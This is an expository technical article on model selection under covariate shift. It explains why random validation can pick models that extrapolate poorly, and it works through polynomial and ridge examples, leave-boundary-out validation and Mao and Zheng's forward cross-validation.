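# Validating on Data Closer to the Target Domain: Choosing Models That Extrapolate under Covariate Shift

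## Covariate shift, extrapolation and the job of a validation set

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs on which a statistical model is used follow a different distribution from its training inputs, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It affects both the fitting of a model and the choice among models. Analysts usually choose a model by setting aside a random part of the labelled sample, fitting several candidates on the rest, and keeping the one with the smallest error on the held-out part. This procedure, random validation, favours whichever candidate does well on inputs like those in the training data, because the held-out data resemble them. Near-target validation instead uses labelled data closer to the inputs on which the model will eventually be used.

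A demand curve shows the problem on a small scale. In *Structural Regularization*, Mao and Zheng (2020) simulated consumers who each divided a fixed income between one good and everything else to maximize utility. They fitted polynomials to the resulting prices and quantities and chose among them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra coefficient. The criterion selected a quadratic that fits well over the observed range of prices but is badly wrong outside it. They also derived a curve from the correct form of the consumers' utility function and fitted it to the same data. That curve is accurate both inside and outside the observed range. An analyst with only the observed prices would therefore see two curves that fit well, even though one is useless for predicting demand outside that range.

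### Source, target and risk

Write $x$ for the input (here the price) and $y$ for the outcome (the quantity). The source domain is the distribution of inputs from which the labelled data come, $P_S(x)$, where "labelled" means that the analyst has $y$ as well as $x$. The target domain, $P_T(x)$, is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the model, usually without labels. Covariate shift is then a pair of conditions:

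$$P_S(x) \neq P_T(x), \qquad P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x).$$

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, credit the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The second condition, that the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same, matters most. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation* explains that training samples give no information about the test data unless some assumption connects the two, and this condition is one such assumption.

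The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on a stated distribution. If $\ell$ is the loss, for instance the squared error, the target risk is

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_T,\; y \sim P(y \mid x)}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big],$$

and the source risk $R_S(f)$ is the same expression with $P_S$ in place of $P_T$.

A tuning parameter, or hyperparameter, is a setting that the analyst fixes before fitting, such as the degree of a polynomial, the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, or when training stops. The setting $\lambda$ produces the model $f_\lambda$. The candidates are the models or settings that the analyst compares. Ideally the analyst would keep the candidate with the lowest $R_T$, but computing $R_T$ requires outcomes from the target domain, which are usually missing.

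### What held-out data estimate

The usual substitute is to fit on one part of a sample and test on another. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces this idea to work by Larson in 1931, and its general form as a way of assessing and selecting models to papers by Stone in 1974 and Geisser in 1975. In the simplest version, the analyst splits the labelled data once. K-fold cross-validation uses the data more fully. The analyst divides the sample at random into $K$ equal parts $D_1, \dots, D_K$, called folds. For each candidate and each fold, the analyst fits the candidate on everything outside $D_k$ to get $f_\lambda^{(-k)}$ and records its average loss on $D_k$. The analyst then averages the $K$ results for each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest average.

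One line of algebra gives the quantity that this average estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{R}_{\mathrm{CV}}(\lambda)\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \ell\big(y, f_\lambda^{(-k)}(x)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_S(f_\lambda^{(-k)})\big].$$

The second equality holds because every point in $D_k$ is drawn from the source domain independently of the model fitted without $D_k$. The same result covers a single held-out set, which is one term of the sum. Cross-validation tends to overstate the error slightly because the models in the formula are fitted to slightly less data than the final one, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes.

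That line does not involve $P_T$. Without shift, this is harmless because the source and target risks are equal. Under covariate shift they generally differ, so a fixed model's average loss on source data is unbiased for the source risk but generally biased for the target risk, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) also state in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. Collecting more source data makes the estimate of the source risk more precise but does not reduce its bias for the target risk.

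In a toy problem that Sugiyama and colleagues ran, ordinary cross-validation chose settings with much higher target error than the best available. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curved function. The source inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs followed one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. A tuning parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the fit favoured source points that resemble the target inputs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the settings chosen by ordinary 10-fold cross-validation had a mean target error of 0.356, while the best available setting in each repetition had a mean of 0.069. When Sugiyama and colleagues multiplied each validation error by an importance weight (the target density divided by the source density at that input), the mean target error of the chosen settings fell to 0.077.

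### Inside the support and outside it

The support of a distribution is the region where its data can fall. More exactly, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Support distinguishes two kinds of covariate shift.

In one kind of covariate shift, the target lies inside the source support and only the proportions change. For example, shoppers might face the same range of prices as before, but with more of the prices near the top. In the other kind, some or all of the target lies outside the source support, and prediction there is extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) make the same distinction in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* and call inference inside the support interpolation.

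Other writers use "extrapolation" more loosely. Sugiyama and colleagues call their toy problem "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training points are few. The source and target are both normal distributions, so the target lies inside the source support and the problem would not count as extrapolation on the strict definition. But of 150 source points, only three or four would typically fall above the centre of the target.

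The distinction matters because the source data contain some evidence about $P(y \mid x)$ at every target input inside the support, however thin, and none at inputs outside it. Chen and Xia prove that when a second distribution extends outside the support of the first, averaging the first one's conditional probabilities over the second can give any value. Source data can then no longer contradict the condition $P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$. This probably explains why Mao and Zheng say of their demand example that the conditional distribution also changes outside the observed prices, although a single rule of consumer choice generates the quantities at every price in their simulation. The source data do not determine a conditional distribution at unobserved prices, so it can be described as either changing or staying the same.

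Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual ones into three groups: a parametric form, such as a straight line, that holds everywhere; a property, such as smoothness or periodicity, that carries over from the support to the region outside it; and a mechanism, such as a physical law. Many methods make such an assumption implicitly. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models of heating load on buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25%, then applied them at 40%. In one run, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, exactly what they predicted at 25%, because a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. The observed average was 25.4. A group of neural networks continued the upward trend and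 predicted an average of 24.5.

Lawal and colleagues built both kinds of shift from the same engineering datasets, so the two can be compared directly. In their "soft" shift, the source and target cover the same range, but the target is concentrated at one end. In their "hard" shift, a cut-off completely separates source from target on five of the seven datasets. For example, it separates concrete up to 28 days old from older concrete, and the coolest 75% of a power plant's hours from the hottest 25%. They tuned every method on a random fifth of its source training data and checked whether the gain over default settings on that fifth predicted the gain on test data. The rank correlation between the two gains, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 on test data from the source, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift.

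That last figure is good evidence that random validation can lose its value, but it doesn't measure extrapolation alone. It pools the five datasets with two in which the relation between input and outcome changed, such as one from an air-quality sensor that aged and went into its first winter. The gains are in the quality of prediction intervals, and they might differ under a score for point predictions.

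How much errors grow outside the support also varies widely between datasets. Across methods, typical errors rose from 0.044–0.061 of the outcome's range to 0.18–0.39 under hard shift. The median method's error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data and 70-fold when predicting the resistance of yacht hulls at high speed.

An analyst may not know which kind of shift they face. Pfister and Bühlmann note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate, especially with several inputs. For example, a dataset can contain many hot days and many dry days but no day that is both hot and dry.

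### What the analyst knows about the target

The remedies depend on what information is available when the choice has to be made. There are four cases.

- The analyst has some labelled target data. The candidates can then compete on those data directly, and no substitute is needed. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, uses this "oracle" selection alongside selection on source data, and warns that it leaks information when the same target data also supply the final score.
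- The analyst has target inputs without labels. Importance weights can then tilt the source validation errors towards the target, provided that the target puts no data where the source has none, a condition that Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. Alternatively, forward cross-validation, which Mao and Zheng propose for cases where the target's input space is known in advance, keeps the source points nearest the target for validation.
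- The analyst knows only the direction of the shift: higher prices, hotter days, later dates. Holding out the end of the source data that lies furthest in that direction gives a validation set on the right side of the training data, even if nobody can say how far away the target is.
- The analyst knows nothing about the target. If the source data come from several distinct domains, such as hospitals or photographic styles, holding out whole domains at least tests the candidates on some shift, though *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) found no reliable gain from one such rule across 14 target domains.

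Near-target validation applies mainly to the second and third cases. It also needs labelled data at varying distances from the target, because a source sample clustered at one point has no closer subset to hold out.

### Choosing a model and knowing how good it is

A validation set can be used to estimate a model's accuracy or to choose between models, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, gives the example of a company considering a new forecasting tool. The company needs to know how accurate the tool is to decide whether it is worth its price, but it only needs to know which of two tools is more accurate to choose between them.

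The second task can be much easier, even without any shift. Let $\mu(x)$ be the true average outcome at $x$. With squared error, the cross-validation score of a method $A$ splits into

$$\widehat{R}_{\mathrm{CV}}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \mu(x_i)\big)^2 + 2Z(A) + \Delta^2(A),$$

where $\Delta^2(A)$ is the method's own excess error and $Z(A)$ is a cross-term. The first term is noise in the outcomes. It dominates the uncertainty in the score, and it is the same for every method, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Under Wager's conditions on how fast the methods improve with more data, $Z(A)$ shrinks faster than $\Delta^2(A)$, and cross-validation ends up picking the better method.

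Wager checked this on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,600 points each. Random forests predicted better than boosted trees. The two methods' cross-validation errors had almost the same distribution over the 1,000 datasets, but within each dataset the forests' error was consistently lower.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the model fitted to the actual training set.

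Covariate shift widens the gap between the two tasks. Let $R_V$ be the risk on whatever distribution the validation data come from. An accurate forecast of performance needs $R_V(f)$ to be close to $R_T(f)$. A good choice needs only that the order carries over:

$$R_V(f) < R_V(g) \iff R_T(f) < R_T(g)$$

for the candidates that matter. If every candidate's error doubled between validation and use, the validation set would give a hopeless forecast and a perfect choice. The opposite also happens, when a validation set gets the general level of error about right and swaps the two leading candidates.

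Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained pools of 48 neural networks with different settings for each of several biological prediction tasks, then compared the networks' ranking on validation data with their ranking on deployment data. On tasks that predict molecular properties, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, including tasks where the deployment molecules differed by design from the training ones, so validation remained useful. On two protein tasks, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10.

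In one of those two tasks, the models ranked differently in validation and deployment. Every training protein had lower fitness, a measure of how well a protein performs, than any protein in the deployment set. The outcomes therefore shifted as well as the inputs, which makes this case harsher than pure covariate shift. The network that did best in deployment was four times as wide as the one selected in validation, with about twice the learning rate and less regularisation. Nagarsekar and colleagues found this pattern consistently when they repeated the experiment. The selected networks had a mean squared error of 22.92 on the deployment proteins, compared with 20.58 for the best in the pool.

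## Why validation data near the target can pick a different model

Two models can change places between validation and use because a model's expected error at a given input is the sum of two quantities, and these grow at different rates beyond the training data. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the fitted model's prediction at $x$ and $\mu(x)$ the true average outcome there. Over repeated training samples of the same size,

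$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\mu(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x).$$

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average fit and the truth. If a model is too rigid to match the truth, more data will not remove its bias. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to the next. A flexible model usually has more variance because it has more coefficients to estimate from the same data. Random validation averages the sum of the two terms over the training range, but their balance can be quite different at a target outside that range.

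### A straight line against a cubic

Suppose an analyst has 100 inputs spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$ and outcomes with noise of variance 1. The truth is a slightly curved line,

$$f(x) = x + c\,\frac{3x^2-1}{2}, \qquad c^2 = 0.15,$$

and the analyst fits two candidates by least squares: a straight line and a cubic. The line cannot bend. The cubic can match the truth exactly, but it has an $x^3$ term that it does not need.

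The Legendre polynomials make the errors easy to calculate. The first four are $P_0 = 1$, $P_1 = x$, $P_2 = (3x^2-1)/2$ and $P_3 = (5x^3-3x)/2$. Any cubic is a weighted sum of these four, and the product of any two different ones averages zero over $[-1,1]$. Least squares can therefore estimate each weight almost independently of the others, and the variance of a degree-$d$ fit at $x$ is about

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}(2k+1)P_k(x)^2.$$

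The true function is $P_1 + cP_2$. The line cannot fit the $cP_2$ term, so its squared bias at $x$ is $c^2P_2(x)^2$, while the cubic has no bias.

The average of $(2k+1)P_k(x)^2$ over the training range is 1 for every $k$, so each extra coefficient adds 0.01 to the average variance. The line has an average variance of 0.02 and an average squared bias of 0.03, and the cubic has an average variance of 0.04. Beyond the training range, the higher terms add far more variance than the lower ones. At $x = 1.5$ the constant still adds 0.01, but the linear term adds 0.07, the quadratic term 0.41 and the cubic term 2.68.

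| Expected squared error, without noise | Average over $[-1,1]$ | At $x = 1.2$ | At $x = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Cubic | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.17 |

If the target is at 1.5, random validation leads to the wrong choice. On average, the cubic has slightly lower error than the line over the training range but more than twice the line's error at the target. Validating at 1.2 leads to choosing the line, which is the better of the two at 1.5 but still a poor model there, with almost all of its error coming from bias.

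In this example, the validation data have to lie some way outside the training range to change which model is chosen. At $x = 1$, the edge of that range, the cubic still leads by 0.16 to 0.19. The order changes at about $x = 1.07$.

### Larger differences are easier to detect

The gap between the two candidates averages 0.01 over the training range but is 0.17 at 1.2. The larger gap is a second reason to validate outside the range, besides the change of order. Even if random validation preferred the right candidate on average, it might need a very large sample to do so reliably.

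The advantage is smaller than 17 to 1 because the comparison is also noisier at 1.2. Most of the outcome noise cancels between the two scores, as in Wager's analysis, but the rest is proportional to the distance between the two fitted curves, which are further apart at 1.2. With 100 validation points inside the training range, this remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.045, more than four times the gap there. With 100 points at 1.2, it is about 0.20, slightly more than the gap there. The analyst therefore needs about a fourteenth as many validation points at 1.2 as in the training range to reach the same ratio of gap to noise.

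These errors are all averages over many training samples, but an analyst has only one. If the noise is normal, the fitted cubic is closer to the truth at 1.2 than the fitted line in about 57% of training samples. Its average error is higher because it is sometimes very far off. By validating at 1.2, the analyst can detect whether their sample is one of those cases and keep the cubic if it isn't. This also works for the target at 1.5, because the errors that the cubic's two extra terms cause at 1.2 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.99.

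In the best case, the analyst could measure each fitted curve's error without noise. If they chose the curve with the lowest average error over the training range, they would pick the cubic in 78% of samples, and the mean squared error at the target would be about 1.7. If they chose the curve with the lowest error at 1.2, the mean squared error at the target would be about 1.0, which is also lower than the 1.32 from always using the line.

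The same tension appears with smoother functions and higher degrees. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, studied least-squares polynomials fitted to imperfect, equally spaced samples on $[-1,1]$ and used beyond 1. As the degree rises, the error that would remain with perfect samples shrinks geometrically, while the error due to imperfect samples grows exponentially. The best degree roughly balances the two. For functions with smoothness parameter $\rho$, size at most $Q$ and sample errors of at most $\varepsilon$, it is about

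$$M^* = \min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N},\; \frac{\log(Q/\varepsilon)}{\log\rho}\Big\},$$

where $N+1$ is the number of samples. Demanet and Townsend prove that, with enough samples, no other procedure, linear or nonlinear, has a meaningfully better guarantee.

The formula for $M^*$ does not contain $x$, so the same degree is close to best at every point beyond 1 where the guarantee holds. This is encouraging for an analyst who validates at one such point and predicts at another. But the formula requires $\rho$, $Q$ and $\varepsilon$, which an analyst seldom knows. A validation set outside the range is one way to find a suitable degree without them.

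The guarantee also weakens quickly with distance. For the function $1/(1+x^2)$, it ends at about $x = 1.41$. At $x = 1.2$, making the samples a thousand times more accurate reduces the worst-case error only about eightfold. A good choice of degree therefore limits extrapolation error but does not make the predictions accurate.

### When the right form is on the list

If the candidates also include a quadratic, its expected squared error is 0.03 over the training range, 0.19 at 1.2 and 0.49 at 1.5, lower than the line's and the cubic's on all three. Based on these average errors, random validation and validation at 1.2 both select the quadratic, which is also the best candidate for the target.

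The quadratic beats the line at every distance because replacing the line with the quadratic removes a squared bias of $0.15\,P_2(x)^2$ and adds a variance of only $0.05\,P_2(x)^2$. Both are multiples of the same function of $x$, so their ratio is 3 to 1 at every input. The choice between the line and the cubic depends on distance because the cubic also adds a term in $P_3(x)^2$, which grows faster than $P_2(x)^2$ beyond the range. Inside the range, removing the bias outweighs this extra term, but further out it does not.

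In this example, where the validation data lie matters only when no candidate has the right form. This is common, and it was true of the polynomials in Mao and Zheng's demand example. When every candidate is wrong, their errors vary differently with distance, so the analyst needs validation data near the target. Even those data can mislead, because with a different true curve the model that predicts best at 1.2 can do worse than another at 1.5.

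### Leaving the boundary out

An analyst who has no labelled data beyond the training range can train on a narrower range and validate on the data left outside it. Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, propose such a method for engineering models, which they call leave-boundary-out. It holds out the data at the boundary of the available set, so the candidate models have to extrapolate to predict them. Their motivating case is design optimization, where an engineer fits a fast regression model to designs with known performance and then uses it to predict the performance of designs unlike any of them.

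Garcia and Naets base the method on the argument that changing a tuning parameter affects error more outside the training distribution than inside it. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), a paper on predicting how long a fusion plasma retains its heat, gives a related reason for using an edge subset in model selection: a random validation subset cannot expose candidates that fit well overall but deteriorate near the boundary.

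Garcia and Naets tested leave-boundary-out in synthetic experiments and then on four real cases from mechanical, process and materials engineering. It consistently improved the regression methods' extrapolation compared with a typical data split. It usually selected simpler models, which is consistent with the polynomial example, where unneeded flexibility does little harm inside the range but a lot outside it.

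Better extrapolation came with somewhat worse interpolation. Likewise, in the polynomial example, an analyst who picks the line for its performance at 1.5 accepts an average error of 0.05 instead of 0.04 over the training range. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the inputs the model will receive. If most of them resemble the training data, the small increase in error there may matter more than the better extrapolation.

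The method also narrowed the difference between two types of regression. One type fits an overall trend and is, in principle, better suited to extrapolation. The other is local, and in these experiments it used radial basis function kernels, which predict from nearby training points and give less weight to more distant ones. In a common version, the weight at distance $r$ is $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ is a tuning parameter. The weight falls to 14% at a distance of $2\ell$ and to about 1% at $3\ell$.

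Inside a dense sample, several values of the length scale $\ell$ can fit almost equally well because every input has close neighbours. Beyond the edge of the sample, the data soon stop influencing the predictions if $\ell$ is short, while a model with a long $\ell$ continues the trend for some distance. This probably explains why local methods had the most to gain from a split that tests them there.

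No validation split can help if every candidate model extrapolates badly. Validating a regression tree on data at the boundary can change the constant it predicts beyond its last split, but cannot make it predict a trend there. Models that do continue a trend can also fail. In *Mathematical model extrapolation testing*, the predictions of ridge and support-vector models differed significantly from the observed values for samples far from the training data.

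### How the best ridge penalty moves with the target

Polynomial degree changes in whole steps. Penalty strength is continuous, and there is more theory on how its best value depends on the target. Ridge regression predicts $y$ from a vector of inputs $x$ with the coefficients $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2.$$

A larger penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients towards zero, which lowers the variance and usually raises the bias.

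An example with two inputs shows how the best penalty can change. Let the true outcome be $y = 2x_1 - x_2$. In the source data, $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ is always zero. With unlimited data, ridge regression estimates the first coefficient as $2/(1+\lambda)$ and the second as zero. On any validation set from the source, $\lambda = 0$ has the lowest error because it gets the first coefficient exactly right.

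Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the target domain. The true outcome there is $2x_1 - x_1 = x_1$, and the prediction is $2x_1/(1+\lambda)$, so the best penalty is $\lambda = 1$. This penalty shrinks the coefficient on $x_1$ from its true value of 2 to 1, which compensates for the missing coefficient on $x_2$. Validating on data partway to the target, where $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, would select $\lambda = 1/3$. That is still too small for the target, but it cuts the squared error there by three quarters compared with no penalty.

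If the true outcome is $2x_1 + x_2$ instead, the omitted effect of $x_2$ adds to the effect of $x_1$, and the best penalty at the target is $-1/3$, which inflates the coefficients. Random validation can therefore set the penalty too low or too high, so choosing a simpler model when extrapolating is not a safe general rule. The protein task of Nagarsekar and colleagues is another counterexample.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, worked out when this problem does not arise. In their basic model the source inputs vary only within one subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and the target inputs within another. They assume an analyst who knows the source distribution fully, which is equivalent to having a very large sample. As the analyst changes the ridge penalty, the target risk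 is then a linear function of the source risk, plus a constant, if any one of three conditions holds:

- one of the two subspaces contains the other;
- the vector of true coefficients lies within the source subspace;
- the true coefficients are random, uncorrelated and of equal variance, in which case the relation holds between the expected risks.

If any one of the three conditions holds, tuning on source data is good enough, although the linear relation is only approximate in a finite sample. The two-input example meets none of them. Its subspaces are two different lines, and the effect of the second true coefficient cannot be learned from the source data.

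LeJeune and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real models. They took six kinds of neural network that locate objects in photographs, all trained on the COCO 2017 image collection, and compared their errors in placing boxes around objects in COCO and in a second collection, VOC 2012. Every model did worse on VOC, but the two sets of errors were approximately linearly related, so errors on COCO were a useful guide for choosing a model for VOC. To explain this, they examined the 512 internal features that one of the networks computes for each object. In both collections, 100 directions accounted for about 96% of the variation. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.855, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the shift did not take the inputs into many new directions.

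With limited data, variance matters as well as bias. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, studied samples in which the number of inputs $p$ and the number of observations $n$ are both large, with ratio $\phi = p/n$. Their first result on covariate shift favours random validation. Suppose the true coefficients are random, with the same variance in every direction. The penalty that minimizes the expected target risk is then

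$$\lambda^* = \frac{\phi}{\mathrm{SNR}},$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. The target distribution does not appear in this formula. Patil and colleagues point out that cross-validation on source data can therefore find the best penalty for any target.

In Bayesian terms, if the coefficients and the noise are normal, ridge regression with this penalty computes the posterior mean of the coefficients given the data. Predicting with that mean minimizes the expected squared error at each input, so the same penalty is best whichever inputs the target contains. The quadratic succeeds in the polynomial example for a similar reason. When the assumptions built into the fit are right, the same setting tends to be right for all inputs.

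Patil and colleagues say such evenly spread coefficients are generally unrealistic. For fixed coefficients, the best penalty generally depends on the target. They assume the source inputs vary in every direction, unlike those in the two-input example. Under this assumption, the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative with fewer inputs than observations, but it can be negative with more, even when the source inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This happens when the noise is low enough and the target inputs vary most in the directions where the coefficients are large. In one numerical example with $\phi = 1.5$, the best penalty was positive for the source and negative for the shifted target.

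When there are more inputs than observations, the sample does not cover some directions, and ridge regression sets the coefficients to zero in those directions even at $\lambda = 0$. The estimate is therefore already shrunk before the analyst adds any penalty. A negative penalty removes some of that shrinkage. This increases variance but can still help when the target depends heavily on the coefficients that the fit has shrunk.

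Patil and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where the task was to predict each digit's numerical value. They shifted the test set in steps by excluding certain digits. With no exclusions, the best penalty was 1.03. Excluding 4 lowered it to 0.48, excluding 3 as well lowered it to 0.00, and excluding 2, 3 and 4 lowered it to −0.48. A penalty chosen on images like the training ones would have been too strong for every shifted test set. However, excluding these digits changes more than the inputs. It also raises the average value to be predicted, which may partly explain why less shrinkage worked better.

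A badly matched penalty does not always increase error much. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves that ridge regression with more inputs than observations can keep the same rate of error under covariate shift as without it, if the target's variation stays concentrated in the same leading directions as the source's and the shift in those directions is bounded. The penalty needs more careful choice when the target varies substantially along directions in which the source varied little.

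Finding the best penalty from these results requires knowing the true coefficients and the target distribution. Patil and colleagues leave open how to find it from data when the coefficients are not evenly spread, a problem they describe as less straightforward. A practical approach is to choose the penalty using validation data near the target, which requires only labelled outcomes from roughly the right region.

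## Forward cross-validation, step by step

Mao and Zheng proposed forward cross-validation for choosing the strength of a penalty. Their penalty pulls a flexible statistical model towards the predictions of an economic theory, rather than towards zero as the ridge penalty does.

### What the penalty does

The analyst starts with two models of the same outcome. The statistical model $h(x;\beta)$, for instance a polynomial, has coefficients $\beta$ and no theory behind them. The economic model derives its predictions from assumptions about behaviour, such as that consumers maximize utility. Let $\beta^M$ be the coefficients with which the statistical model comes closest to reproducing the economic model's predictions. With squared errors, Mao and Zheng's estimate is

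$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_\beta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - h(x_i;\beta)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\beta-\beta^M\|^2.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the theory has no influence and the result is ordinary least squares. When $\lambda$ is very large, the coefficients approach $\beta^M$, so the statistical model approximates the theory as closely as possible.

The formula becomes simple when the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that the columns of input data are at right angles to each other and have length 1. In that case,

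$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\beta^M,$$

where $\hat\beta_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is the least-squares estimate. The result is a weighted average of data and theory. At $\lambda = 1$ they count equally, and at $\lambda = 3$ the theory gets three quarters of the weight. Mao and Zheng also give this a Bayesian reading, in which the theory is prior knowledge.

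The weighted average makes it easy to see why the best $\lambda$ depends on the target. Suppose the statistical model has the right form, and let $V(x)$ be the variance of its least-squares prediction at $x$. Let $B(x)$ be the error of the prediction that uses $\beta^M$. The expected squared error at $x$ is then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2 V(x) + \Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2 B(x)^2,$$

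which is smallest at

$$\lambda^*(x) = \frac{V(x)}{B(x)^2}.$$

Outside the training range, $V(x)$ usually grows fast, as it did for the cubic. Random validation will choose too small a $\lambda$ for the target if the theory's error grows more slowly than $V(x)$, and too large a $\lambda$ if the theory breaks down outside the range.

A companion paper, *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models* (2020), shows how large the effect can be. In one simulation, the variance of a quadratic model was 0.21 inside the training range and 28.5 outside it, in units of $10^{-4}$. The economic model's squared error was about the same in both regions, at 1,311 inside and 1,252 outside. By the formula above, the best $\lambda$ outside the range would be about 140 times the best $\lambda$ inside it. This estimate is rough because the quadratic model was also biased.

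### The split

Forward cross-validation has five steps.

1. Split the labelled sample into a far part and a near part, with the near part closer to the target. Mao and Zheng define "closer" by the Hausdorff distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are.
2. Divide the far part into folds.
3. For each candidate $\lambda$ and each far fold, fit the model on the other far folds. Compute its error on the omitted fold and the near part together.
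4. Average these errors over the rounds and keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average.
5. Refit the model with that $\lambda$ on the whole sample, including the near part.

Mao and Zheng illustrate the procedure with six folds and a single input. Number the folds along a line from 1 to 6, with the target beyond fold 6:

| Round | Training folds | Validation folds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 6 |
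| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 and 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 and 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 and 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 and 6 |

In the paper's prose, as in this table, the far part has $K-1$ folds and the near part is the $K$th, but in its formal algorithm the far part alone has $K$ folds.

The rounds are not equally hard if each fold is a continuous stretch of the line. In round 5, the model must predict two folds' distance beyond its training data. In round 1, half the validation data lie at the end furthest from the target, so the score also rewards extrapolation away from the target. Assigning the far points to folds at random avoids both effects. Error on the omitted fold then measures ordinary prediction inside the range, and only error on the near part measures extrapolation.

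The analyst has to re-estimate everything that is estimated from data in every round, including any parameters of the economic model. Fitting the economic model once to the full sample would use information from the near part, so the validation errors would make the theory look better than it is.

### How much the near part counts

With six equal folds, the near part is a sixth of the sample but half of every validation set. Each far point enters the score once, and each near point enters it five times. If the near part has $n_N$ points and the far part has $n_F$ points in $m$ equal folds, the near part's share of the score is

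$$\alpha = \frac{n_N}{n_N + n_F/m}.$$

The number of folds therefore affects what the procedure selects for, although analysts often choose it for convenience. Suppose 100 of 600 points are in the near part. Its weight is 29% if the other 500 points are divided into two folds, 50% with five folds, 67% with ten, and 99% with one far point per fold. If the near part instead shrinks along with the other folds, its weight stays at 50%, but it covers a narrower strip closer to the target.

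The exact share often matters little, because candidates differ much more outside the training range than inside it. In the polynomial example, the cubic beat the straight line by 0.01 on average inside the range and lost by 0.17 at 1.2. A score that combined those two averages would favour the line once the point at 1.2 had about 6% of the weight, so one half is far more than enough.

In other cases, the far half of the score is useful because it penalizes a $\lambda$ that happens to suit a few noisy near points but fits badly everywhere else. It also protects accuracy on source inputs. However, a large difference between candidates inside the range can outweigh a smaller difference near the target.

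All five rounds score the same near points, with the same noise in their outcomes, and any two rounds share three of their four training folds. The five scores therefore provide less than five times the evidence of one. If the near part is small or unusual, averaging over rounds will do little to correct for that.

### What refitting changes

During selection, the model never trains on the near part. The final refit puts those points back, so the final model extrapolates from data closer to the target. Suppose an analyst has auctions with 5 to 30 bidders and uses those with 26 to 30 as the near part. The validation errors then come from models trained on auctions with at most 25 bidders and tested on auctions with up to five more. The final model trains on auctions with up to 30 bidders and may have to predict for auctions with 50.

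Refitting also changes the strength of the penalty, even though $\lambda$ stays the same. Mao and Zheng's objective adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so the data term grows with the sample while the penalty term does not. For a single coefficient on an input with mean square 1, the weight on the theory is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}.$$

If forward cross-validation selects $\lambda = 400$ with 400 training points, the data and the theory have equal weight. Refitting on 600 points with the same $\lambda$ lowers the theory's weight to 40%.

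Whether this is desirable depends on why the theory helped. If it helped by reducing noise in the coefficient, the same $\lambda$ remains right, because the best value is $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ at every sample size, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\delta$ is the error in the theory's coefficient. More data make the least-squares estimate more reliable, so the theory should count for less.

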